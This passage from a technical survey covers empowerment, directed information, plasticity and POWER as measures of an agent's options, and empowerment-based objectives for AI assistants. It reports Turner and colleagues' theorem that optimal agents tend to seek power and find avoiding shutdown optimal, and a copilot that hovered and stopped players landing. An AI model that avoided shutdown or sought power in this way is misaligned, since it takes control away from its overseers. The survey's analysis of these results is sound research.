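2. The sender picks a strategy at the start and never revises it, so the channel from strategies to outputs has no feedback. Verdú and Han had already proved a coding theorem for channels with memory but no feedback, and it applies to this one.
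3. They showed that the mutual information between strategy and outputs equals the directed information from inputs to outputs.
4. They showed that some random choice of strategies reproduces any rule for choosing inputs at random in response to the past. The search for the maximum can therefore run over such rules, which are much simpler than distributions over strategies.

The result is an operational theorem for directed information. It assumes finite input and output sets, noiseless feedback to the sender, and a horizon that grows without limit. According to the paper, its methods extend beyond finite sets.

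Shannon showed that feedback does not increase the capacity of a channel without memory, so both levers stay at 0.531 bits per pull even if the operator watches the platform. But feedback can make coding much easier. With the sticking lever, the operator can repeat each pull until the platform moves. This takes 1.88 pulls per bit on average, or 0.531 bits per pull, which equals the capacity.

The formula becomes simple when the channel's state is its last output, as it is for an agent that can see the state of its world. Jun Chen and Toby Berger published a result for this case in 2005. The capacity is

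C = max over p(a|s) of Σ π(s) I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, S′ is the next one, and π(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in s in the long run. The sender needs to remember only the current state.

Suppose an agent moves between a workshop and a corridor. In the workshop it can stay or leave, while in the corridor every action leads back to the workshop. One-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit in the workshop and 0 bits in the corridor. If the agent leaves the workshop with probability 0.5, it transmits the full 1 bit on each step taken there, but it spends a third of its time in the corridor and averages 0.667 bits per step. Leaving with probability 0.382 raises the average to 0.694 bits per step, which is the capacity.

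This capacity is a property of the whole world, not of either room. Over ten steps, an agent that starts in the workshop can produce 144 different histories, or 7.17 bits, and one that starts in the corridor can produce 89, or 6.48 bits. The gap stays at about 0.69 bits over longer runs. Over a thousand steps both totals are close to 694 bits, so the gap has almost no effect on the average per step. Tsur and colleagues leave the starting state out of their definition of feedback capacity because it doesn't matter under mild regularity conditions. Empowerment is meant to help an agent judge which states are better, but in a world like this one, the agent can't use the long-run quantity that has a coding theorem for that purpose.

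The starting state can matter if the agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. Tsur and colleagues state their theorem for strongly connected channels, in which suitable inputs can lead from any state to any other. A cart balancing a pole does not meet this condition, because once the pole leans too far, the cart cannot bring it upright again. In such a world, the long-run rate differs between states in which the agent can still save the pole and states in which it cannot. The rate is the same for a steady pole and one that the agent can only just save, although the difference between those two guided the greedy controller in the 2008 experiment.

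When the receiver cannot see the state, there is usually no simple formula for the capacity. Tatikonda and Mitter replace the hidden state with a running estimate of it and treat finding the capacity as a sequential decision problem whose reward at each step is the information transmitted. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning to solve such problems for channels with large alphabets.

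### Closed-loop empowerment

In his 2011 doctoral thesis, Philippe Capdepuy applied directed information to empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give his definition as

E = max over policies of I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ)

The original definition is open-loop because it uses fixed sequences of actions. Capdepuy's is closed-loop because it takes the maximum over policies in which each action can depend on earlier observations. If both versions use the same outcome, the closed-loop value is never lower, since every fixed sequence of actions is also a permitted policy.

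The measures also differ in what they count as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues used only the last sensor reading, whereas Capdepuy used all of them. Abel and colleagues present the original measure as a special case of the newer one, but their proof uses the whole sequence of observations as the outcome for both. On the open grid after two steps, the last reading alone gives 3.70 bits, while the whole sequence gives 4.64.

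Watching the platform move can help an operator even when the chosen outcome doesn't show the benefit. Suppose an operator pulls the lever twice without knowing whether it is one of the random half of days on which the electrician reverses the wiring. An operator who watches the first movement can work out the wiring and then send the platform either way on the second pull. An operator who commits to both pulls in advance gets the second movement right only half the time.

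The watchful operator has 1 bit of empowerment over the final movement and the other has 0, but both have 1 bit if the outcome is the full record. An observer who sees both movements can tell whether the two pulls were the same or different, so even the operator who commits in advance can send 1 bit. Empowerment over the full record correctly measures what each operator could communicate, but it doesn't capture the watchful operator's advantage in controlling the platform.

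Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, showed how to calculate the directed information step by step. The value of a state is the information the agent can transmit in the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows:

I(s) = I(A; S′ | s) + E[I(S′)]

Planning algorithms use an equation of the same form for rewards. The test problem was where to put a firehouse in a grid city. In a city without fences, the block with the highest long-horizon value also had the shortest average distance to all the others. In a city with fences, the map of values was qualitatively similar to the map of average distances.

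These values rank states because they include the small, lasting differences in total information that disappear in the average per step. But the feedback coding theorem concerns only the average. Tiomkin and Tishby offer no theorem that gives the differences their own meaning, so using them to rank states rests on the resemblance between the maps.

### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues asked the opposite question of how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They call this influence plasticity, a word neuroscientists use for the capacity of neural circuits to change with experience. They measure it as the directed information from observations to actions.

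Massey's definition starts both sequences at the first step, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether an agent has stopped adapting late in its training. Abel and colleagues therefore defined a generalized directed information between any two windows of time. The influence of X between steps a and b on Y between steps c and d is

I(X from a to b → Y from c to d) = Σ I(Xₐ…Xₖ; Yᵢ | X₁…Xₐ₋₁, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), where k is the smaller of b and i

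The sum runs over steps i from max(a, c) to d. Conditioning on everything before the window avoids counting the effects of an earlier common cause as influence within the window.

In their framework, an agent is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. Because the two have the same form, we can swap their roles. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, for instance, Alice's influence on Bob's play equals his responsiveness to hers. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

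The result concerns a particular agent in a particular environment, so it involves no maximization, and "empowerment" here means the influence the agent actually exerts. The proof consists of writing out both definitions and noting that they are the same expression, so the result follows from the definitions alone.

The symmetry has a further use because Abel and colleagues also define plasticity as a maximum over environments. The feedback coding theorem applies to that version when the roles of agent and environment are exchanged. The maximum is the long-run rate at which someone who controlled everything an agent saw could send messages to someone who watched only its actions, as a trainer might signal to a colleague through a dog's behaviour.

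That differs considerably from what people usually mean by adaptability. The agent that copies a random lamp gains almost 1 bit of plasticity every second, while one that sees once which of two doors hides food, and goes to that door for the rest of its life, gains at most 1 bit in total from what it learned. An operational theorem does connect directed information to the value of observations in gambling. Tsur and colleagues report that the directed information from a stream of tips to the winners of a series of horse races equals the extra growth rate of an ideal gambler's wealth. But that theorem relates the tips to the winners, not to the gambler's actions, so it doesn't support plasticity.

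**The conservation law.** Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the mutual information between two sequences is the sum of the directed information each way, where the second direction counts only observations that came before each action:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

For the lamp and the unconnected buttons, this gives 9 = 0 + 9. Abel and colleagues extended the law to arbitrary windows of time. The law is an identity that follows from the rules for splitting up mutual information, so it is an internal property. Despite the law's name, the total can rise or fall with the behaviour of the agent or the environment.

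**The tension theorem.** The total does have a ceiling, since a sequence cannot carry more information than its number of symbols allows. Over a given pair of windows, an agent's plasticity and empowerment therefore add up to at most the smaller of two numbers: the number of actions times log₂ of the available actions, and the number of observations times log₂ of the possible observations. (The formula printed in the paper counts one symbol too few in each window. For a single step it would give a ceiling of zero, although a lever that always works transmits 1 bit.)

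With two actions and two observations, plasticity and empowerment can total at most 10 bits over ten steps. The agent that copies the lamp has 9 bits of plasticity, so it can have at most 1 bit of empowerment. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn the most from it there. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can influence it the most.

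Abel and colleagues correctly conclude from the theorem that an agent cannot maximize both plasticity and empowerment over the same windows. They also write that an agent's plasticity strictly determines the levels of empowerment it can achieve, but an upper limit doesn't support that claim. An agent with 1 bit of each under a ceiling of 10 bits may be able to increase both. The limit depends on the sizes of the alphabets and not on any task, so it too is an internal property.

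Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, but they leave a full conceptual analysis to later work. The proposal rightly excludes a rock, which does nothing, and a clock, which does not respond to its surroundings. It works less well for systems that behave predictably.

Every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, as the paper acknowledges. For example, when a mouse learns its way through a fixed maze, its movements fully determine its observations, so the observations add no information to a record of those movements. The paper suggests measuring how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since the maze may look random to a mouse that forgets.

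By the same symmetry, an agent that follows a fixed rule has zero empowerment. A thermostat's switching follows entirely from the temperatures it has recorded, so its actions add no information to a record of those temperatures, however strongly it heats the room. The same holds for a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest. Either system would have empowerment above zero if it sometimes acted at random. We could avoid assigning zero to fixed rules by taking the maximum over all possible policies, as Capdepuy did, but the thermostat would then have the same empowerment as any other controller connected to the same heater and sensor.

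## What empowerment implies about reaching goals

Most people who use empowerment want to know whether an agent can get what it wants, whereas the coding theorem is about messages. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. They also showed that an agent with high empowerment may be unable to attain any of its goals.

### From attainment to empowerment

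Their setting has a person with one of N possible goals and an AI assistant that controls part of the environment without knowing the goal. The person acts for T steps, and the resulting sequence of states is the trajectory. A goal is a set of trajectories that would satisfy it. The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

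Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. If four goals are equally likely and each leads to a different room, goal revelation is 2 bits. If the person acts the same way whatever their goal, it is zero.

The floor starts from C(g), the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combined these probabilities into a measure of individual power:

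I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, two certain goals count the same as four goals that can each be attained with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, the two certain goals give 1 bit and the four uncertain ones give 0.

**Fano's inequality.** Suppose no trajectory can satisfy two goals. An observer sees which goal the trajectory satisfied and guesses that the person was pursuing it. The guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so the observer's error rate is at most P = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain at that error rate, which gives the floor:

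B = log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1)

Here h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. If P is higher than the error rate of random guessing, (N − 1)/N, the floor is zero.

For four goals, each attained 80 per cent of the time, ζ = 1 gives P = 0.2 and B = 2 − 0.722 − 0.317 = 0.961 bits, so the person's empowerment must be at least 0.961 bits. With ζ = 2, P rises to 0.36 and the lower bound drops to 0.487 bits, although the person's abilities are the same. The actual goal revelation depends on what happens when the person fails.

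| Outcome of the 20 per cent of attempts that fail | Goal revelation |
|---|---|
| The person ends up in one of the other three rooms at random | 0.961 bits |
| The person is left in the hallway | 1.6 bits |
| Each goal fails in its own recognizable way | 2 bits |

The lower bound is exact if the person ends up in a random wrong room whenever they miss the intended one, so no higher bound follows from the attainment probabilities alone.

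The goal affects the states only through the person's actions, so by Massey's converse the trajectory cannot reveal more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states. The corresponding rule for ordinary mutual information does not apply to people who react to what they see. Suppose the states change at random and the person nods if the first state matches their goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but someone who knows whether the person nodded can use the states to infer the goal. Directed information exceeds goal revelation by the influence that the goal does not explain, such as a random choice between two routes to the same room. This excess is zero for a person who follows a fixed plan for each goal.

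The outcome here is the whole trajectory. Closed-loop empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour.

Conversely, the theorem limits how often someone with low empowerment can reach their goals. With 0.5 bits, a person given one of four mutually exclusive goals can attain it at most about 65 per cent of the time, averaged over the four goals. With 0 bits, the limit is 25 per cent, the same as chance. The theorem gives only an upper limit, which even someone with high empowerment may be unable to reach.

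### Switches that serve no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how badly the guarantee can fail in an environment that amounts to a hallway with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each of the person's possible goals is to be in a particular room, and they have three steps. The assistant can either lock the doors and let the switches work, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

| | Switches work, doors locked | Doors open, switches frozen |
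|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0% | 100% |

With working switches, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories. With open doors there are 13, because the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps or stay in the hallway. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors. It would make the same choice under the original measure, which counts only final states, because the person can reach 64 switch settings but only five locations. The gap in the trajectory measure grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps.

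A designer could fix this example by counting only the person's final location as the outcome. Empowerment would then be 0 bits with the doors locked and 2.32 bits with them open. But the designer would have to know that people care about rooms and not switches, and much of empowerment's appeal was that nobody had to specify what people care about.

### A rewired interface

Goal revelation takes account of goals, but it can be high even when the person attains none of them. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two possible goals and, 90 per cent of the time, attains whichever one they pursue. The other 10 per cent of attempts fail in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Someone then swaps the two outcomes, but the person keeps acting as before.

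Goal revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome. The chance of attaining either goal falls from 90 per cent to zero, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero. If a measure stays the same when we relabel the outcomes, no value of it can guarantee that a person attains their goals.

The result assumes that the person keeps behaving the same way. Someone who noticed the swap could reverse their choices and again succeed 90 per cent of the time, so the example applies to people who do not know about the fault or cannot adapt to it.

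### A floor from records of use

The floor based on Fano's inequality needs goals that exclude each other, and it needs success rates for goals the person may never pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived another that applies to overlapping goals and uses two figures from records of ordinary use. Let p be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and let q be the chance that a trajectory satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. Goal revelation is then at least

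p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is the relative entropy between the success rate under pursuit and the success rate by chance. The proof starts from the fact that goal revelation is a mutual information, and therefore a relative entropy. Reducing each pair of goal and trajectory to a yes or no, for whether the trajectory satisfied the goal, cannot increase that relative entropy.

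For the person who attains each of four goals in 80 per cent of attempts and otherwise stays in the hallway, q is 0.2 and the floor is 1.2 bits. This is closer to the true value of 1.6 bits than the earlier floor of 0.961. If the goals overlapped so that trajectories satisfied two of the four on average, q would be 0.5 and the floor would fall to 0.278 bits.

The formula also gives a positive number when people do worse than chance. If the person always ends up in a room they didn't want, p is 0, q is 0.25 and the floor is 0.415 bits. Anyone using the formula to monitor a deployed system must therefore check that p is higher than q. They also need to know which goal each user was pursuing, which ordinary logs may not record. The paper recommends the floor for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system for raising the floor would corrupt the measurement.

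### Random environments

The switches and the rewired interface are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations to see how closely the quantities agree in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person took the best action for whichever goal they had.

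On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. The average individual power was 1.228 bits, which corresponds to reaching each goal about 47 per cent of the time.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip sets the baseline too high. The state with the highest floor had the highest goal revelation in 41.8 per cent of environments and typically ranked near the top in the rest. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulations also favour agreement because they contain no useless switches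 or rewired outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham proved that, when every outcome counts as a goal, ζ = 1 and a rational person makes a single choice, individual power is at least as high as empowerment. The probabilities of attaining each goal must therefore add up to at least 2^E, where E is the empowerment in bits. For the lever that reverses in 10 per cent of pulls, E is 0.531, so the total must be at least 1.44, and it is actually 1.8. The minimum is the same for the lever that sticks, where the actual total is 1.53. But 0.469 of that is the probability of a stuck platform, which hardly anyone would want.

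### Skills and worst-case adaptation

Reinforcement learning researchers have applied the same mathematics to whole policies. In unsupervised skill learning, an agent practises without a reward so that it can learn later tasks faster. It learns a set of policies, or skills, that maximize the mutual information I(S; Z) between the choice of skill Z and the states S it visits, so that an observer can infer the skill from where the agent goes. The maximum is a channel capacity, with policies as the inputs instead of action sequences.

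Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this maximum equals the smallest worst-case penalty for adapting to an unknown task. Their proof depends on a theorem about data compression. Suppose an engineer must design one code for data that may come from any of several known sources. The code will use more digits than one designed for the true source, and the smallest achievable worst-case excess is called the minimax redundancy. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits Robert Gallager with proving that this equals the capacity of a channel whose input is the source and whose output is the data. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes capacity as the "radius" of the set of distributions, because it is the relative entropy from the centre,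 where the best compromise between the sources lies, to the most distant member.

For example, someone who doesn't know whether the robot will wait or push the crate should design a code as if the crate moved 20 per cent of the time. The code uses an average of 0.322 extra digits whether the robot waits or pushes, and no other code has a lower worst case. (The figures ignore rounding to whole digits.) This gives empowerment an operational meaning that requires no sender, but it measures the extra code length due to an observer's ignorance, not what the robot can achieve.

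Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the sources with policies. Each policy has a distribution over states, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each one, with later steps counting for less. The agent starts with a distribution ρ, an adversary chooses a reward for every state, and the agent moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

regret + D(ρ*‖ρ)

where regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. The agent chooses ρ* to make this cost as small as possible. According to the theorem, the best starting distribution is the average over the skills that maximize I(S; Z), and the worst-case cost from there equals the maximum of I(S; Z).

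This is because the agent can always move all the way to the best policy's distribution, which leaves it with no regret. Its total penalty is therefore at most the relative entropy from ρ to the most distant policy. An adversary who can set rewards of any size can force the penalty up to that maximum by making the regret from any partial move too large. The paper describes the result as minimizing regret, but in the worst case the regret is zero and the whole penalty is relative entropy. The theorem identifies the best performance at a task, but the definition of the task already includes an information penalty, so it falls short of an operational theorem.

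Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons to include this cost. It could stop the agent from overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward, or it could represent the difficulty of learning. Under the second interpretation, the agent adapts by taking one exact step of natural gradient descent directly in the space of state distributions. Natural gradient descent is an optimization method that measures step size by how much a distribution changes. A real agent would have to explore to find out how changes to its policy affect the states it visits, and the theorem does not include that effort. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic.

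The theorem also does not show that the skills include a good policy for every task. Suppose an agent divides its time among three rooms and can use any mixture of these policies:

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Relative entropy from the skills' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.447 bits |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.447 bits |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.064 bits |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses A and B equally often and never uses C, which is too close to their average to be distinctive. Yet C is the best policy if the reward is in room 3. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward function, but that there are normally no more distinct skills than states. The number of policies that are each optimal for some reward can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of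 states. With ten states and four actions, the agent would normally learn at most ten skills, while up to 1,048,576 policies could each be optimal for some reward.

In 2021, they knew of no practical algorithm that would find all of these policies. Later researchers have tried replacing mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) notes that mutual information rewards only skills that an observer can tell apart, and describes METRA, a method that uses a measure based on Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that repeatedly maximizing another such measure can find the policies that mutual information misses.

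### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured an agent's options without using information theory. Their measure, POWER, is the average reward that an agent could obtain from a state if someone chose its reward function at random:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s under reward function R. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total to an average per step.

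Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 0.5. If the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there, its POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two states and 0.93 for 13. Empowerment grows without limit as the number of options increases, but POWER levels off because an extra option is rarely much better than the best existing one.

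POWER also differs between the two levers, although each has a capacity of 0.531 bits. If the agent has one pull and must accept the result, its POWER is 0.633 with the lever that reverses and 0.589 with the lever that sticks.

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can miss differences in control over the path to an outcome. Consider two buildings in which an agent passes through one of two middle rooms and ends in one of two end rooms. In the first, each middle room leads to a different end room. In the second, each leads to both. In both buildings, empowerment over the final state is 1 bit after one step and 1 bit after two. But the agent can choose the middle room and the end room independently only in the second building, and POWER is higher there. They acknowledge that using the whole trajectory as the outcome might fix this problem. In this example it would, giving 1 bit for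 the first building and 2 bits for the second. They also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, although POWER also requires choosing a discount factor.

POWER is defined as expected performance at a task, so no theorem is needed to connect it to reaching goals. Its weakness is that it depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore considered every way of reassigning the rewards to different states. They proved that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has higher POWER in at least half of the reassignments that give the two states different POWER. By a similar argument, if an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and has several other states in which it could remain, avoiding shutdown is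 optimal under most reassignments.

However, an optimal agent does not always move towards higher POWER. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. Going to the second state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the first would be a detour.

POWER can also overstate what a real agent could do. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so a calculation that assumes optimal play treats every ticket buyer as able to win. Turner and colleagues proposed a variant that uses only the policies the agent would actually find. Empowerment has the same problem, because its maximum includes action sequences that the agent might never discover. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by calculating individual power from a model of how people behave, but their figures are only as accurate as that model.

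## Human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants

To help someone, an AI assistant usually has to work out what the person wants, and acting on a wrong guess can leave them worse off. Several researchers have proposed that assistants instead preserve or increase the person's empowerment, so the person can pursue whatever goals they have.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani made this case in 2017 in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, whose title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes Salge and Polani's proposal as combining the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the influence of the person's actions on the robot.

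### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who always headed straight for a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. One version kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every move the person made. The other sampled 1,000 possible futures and favoured positions from which the person and the blocks could end up in many different states. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side:

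| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but was slower than goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals.

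Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers ran ten random simulations from each state and used the variance of the craft's final positions as a bonus when training the copilot. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts with this copilot and in 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus.

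Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site, although they could not see where it was. The study therefore shows that the bonus helps when added to a task reward, not that it can replace one. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

Variance is also a poor substitute for empowerment in some cases. A craft that can reach only the positions −10 and 10 has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that can reach all 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 has 4.39 bits. If each craft ends at all of its reachable positions equally often, the first has a variance of 100 and the second only 36.7. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving the player more control.

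### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a quantity that they could estimate from ordinary behaviour. They dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment and took the mutual information between actions and later states while the person and the assistant behave as they normally do. They called the result effective empowerment:

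E = average of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is ten steps. The factor γᵗ gives later actions less weight.

Without the maximum, the quantity is only a lower bound on the channel capacity for the same action and outcome, and it depends on the person's habits. The operator of a lever that always works has 1 bit of empowerment. If she always raises the platform, her effective empowerment is 0 bits, and if she raises it nine times in ten, it is 0.469 bits. The measure doesn't distinguish an option she never uses from one she doesn't have, and an assistant could increase her effective empowerment by making her less predictable.

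The mutual information that Myers and colleagues use also lacks the geometric meaning of capacity. They equate it with the relative entropy between the average outcome and the most distant one, but the two are equal only when the mutual information is at its maximum. For the operator who raises the platform nine times in ten, the most distant outcome is 3.32 bits from the average.

Effective empowerment can also count prediction as influence, as in the earlier example of the robot with the umbrella, because it no longer separates actions from whatever prompts them. If someone taps the table before going to the kitchen and claps before going to the garden, and does each equally often, the taps and claps share 1 bit of mutual information with the person's later location, even though they don't affect it.

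Myers and colleagues did prove a link to reward. They assumed a person who takes better actions more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how strongly they favour the better ones. If γ is close enough to 1, then

average reward ≥ (e/β) √E

where e is about 2.718. This is a one-sided bound, and it rests on an assumption that the person's reward function comes from a distribution spread evenly over all states. That assumption excludes the hallway with useless switches from the previous section, because it makes people as likely to care about switch settings as about rooms.

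To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to identify which later state actually followed a given moment. One network's input included the person's action and another's did not. The difference between their scores shows how much the action changed the probability of the later state, and the assistant received this difference as its reward.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a partner program trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for one that acted at random, 39.2 for one that inferred the partner's rewards and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. Their assistant also scored highest in two other kitchens. But reward inference did worse than acting at random in the cramped kitchen and about as well in the other two, so the experiment does not show how empowerment compares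 with goal inference that works.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that rested on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. They trained it as follows:

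1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate the probability of the text after the cut, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total surprise, −log₂ of its probability, is below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch when given the text before the cut.

With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability of at least 80 per cent. With η = 4, the minimum is 6.25 per cent, which a stretch of 20 tokens reaches if each token has a probability of about 87 per cent.

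The justification is an upper bound. Let X be the next token the person would write and F the future text, with everything conditional on the text so far. Then

I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X|F) ≤ H(X)

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the person has little effective empowerment in writing it. The assistant can write it without taking away much of the person's influence.

The bound does not show which unpredictable text matters. In Ellis and colleagues' model of the editor, nobody deletes text, so the later program always contains the token the person wrote. If F is the whole later program, H(X|F) is zero and effective empowerment equals the entropy of the next token. An arbitrary variable name then counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm.

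The entropy estimate is also rough, because it uses only the token the person wrote. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits, but the estimate is 0.32 bits whenever the person writes the more likely one. Training never calculates how much empowerment the person has after accepting a suggestion.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model standing in for the programmer. This larger model accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. They compared the assistants with untrained models and with models trained on suggestions of fixed or random length.

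| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Problems solved with the new training | Problems solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

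The standard errors are as high as 2 percentage points, so the fifth comparison could be due to chance. The others are clearer, although the simulated programmer had also written the programs used in training, and real programmers may be harder to predict. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on fixed or random lengths, but in the full results that is about the largest improvement.

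In a second experiment, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training with η = 4, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's. They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant and 12.9 from the other. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person rather than 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

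These results support training an assistant to stop when it is unsure what comes next. They do not show that empowerment explains the benefit, because a developer might train an assistant the same way just to avoid annoying its users, without considering empowerment.

Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner used effective empowerment to evaluate language-model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025). According to Ellis and colleagues, the study found a high correlation between effective empowerment and performance on web tasks. We would expect some correlation, since the actions of an agent that reliably attains many different goals must carry a lot of information about the results. But the correlation does not show that raising an agent's effective empowerment would make it better at its tasks, or that raising a user's would help the user.

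### Bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. They trained assistants to help the user, and counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

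| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: assistant raises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
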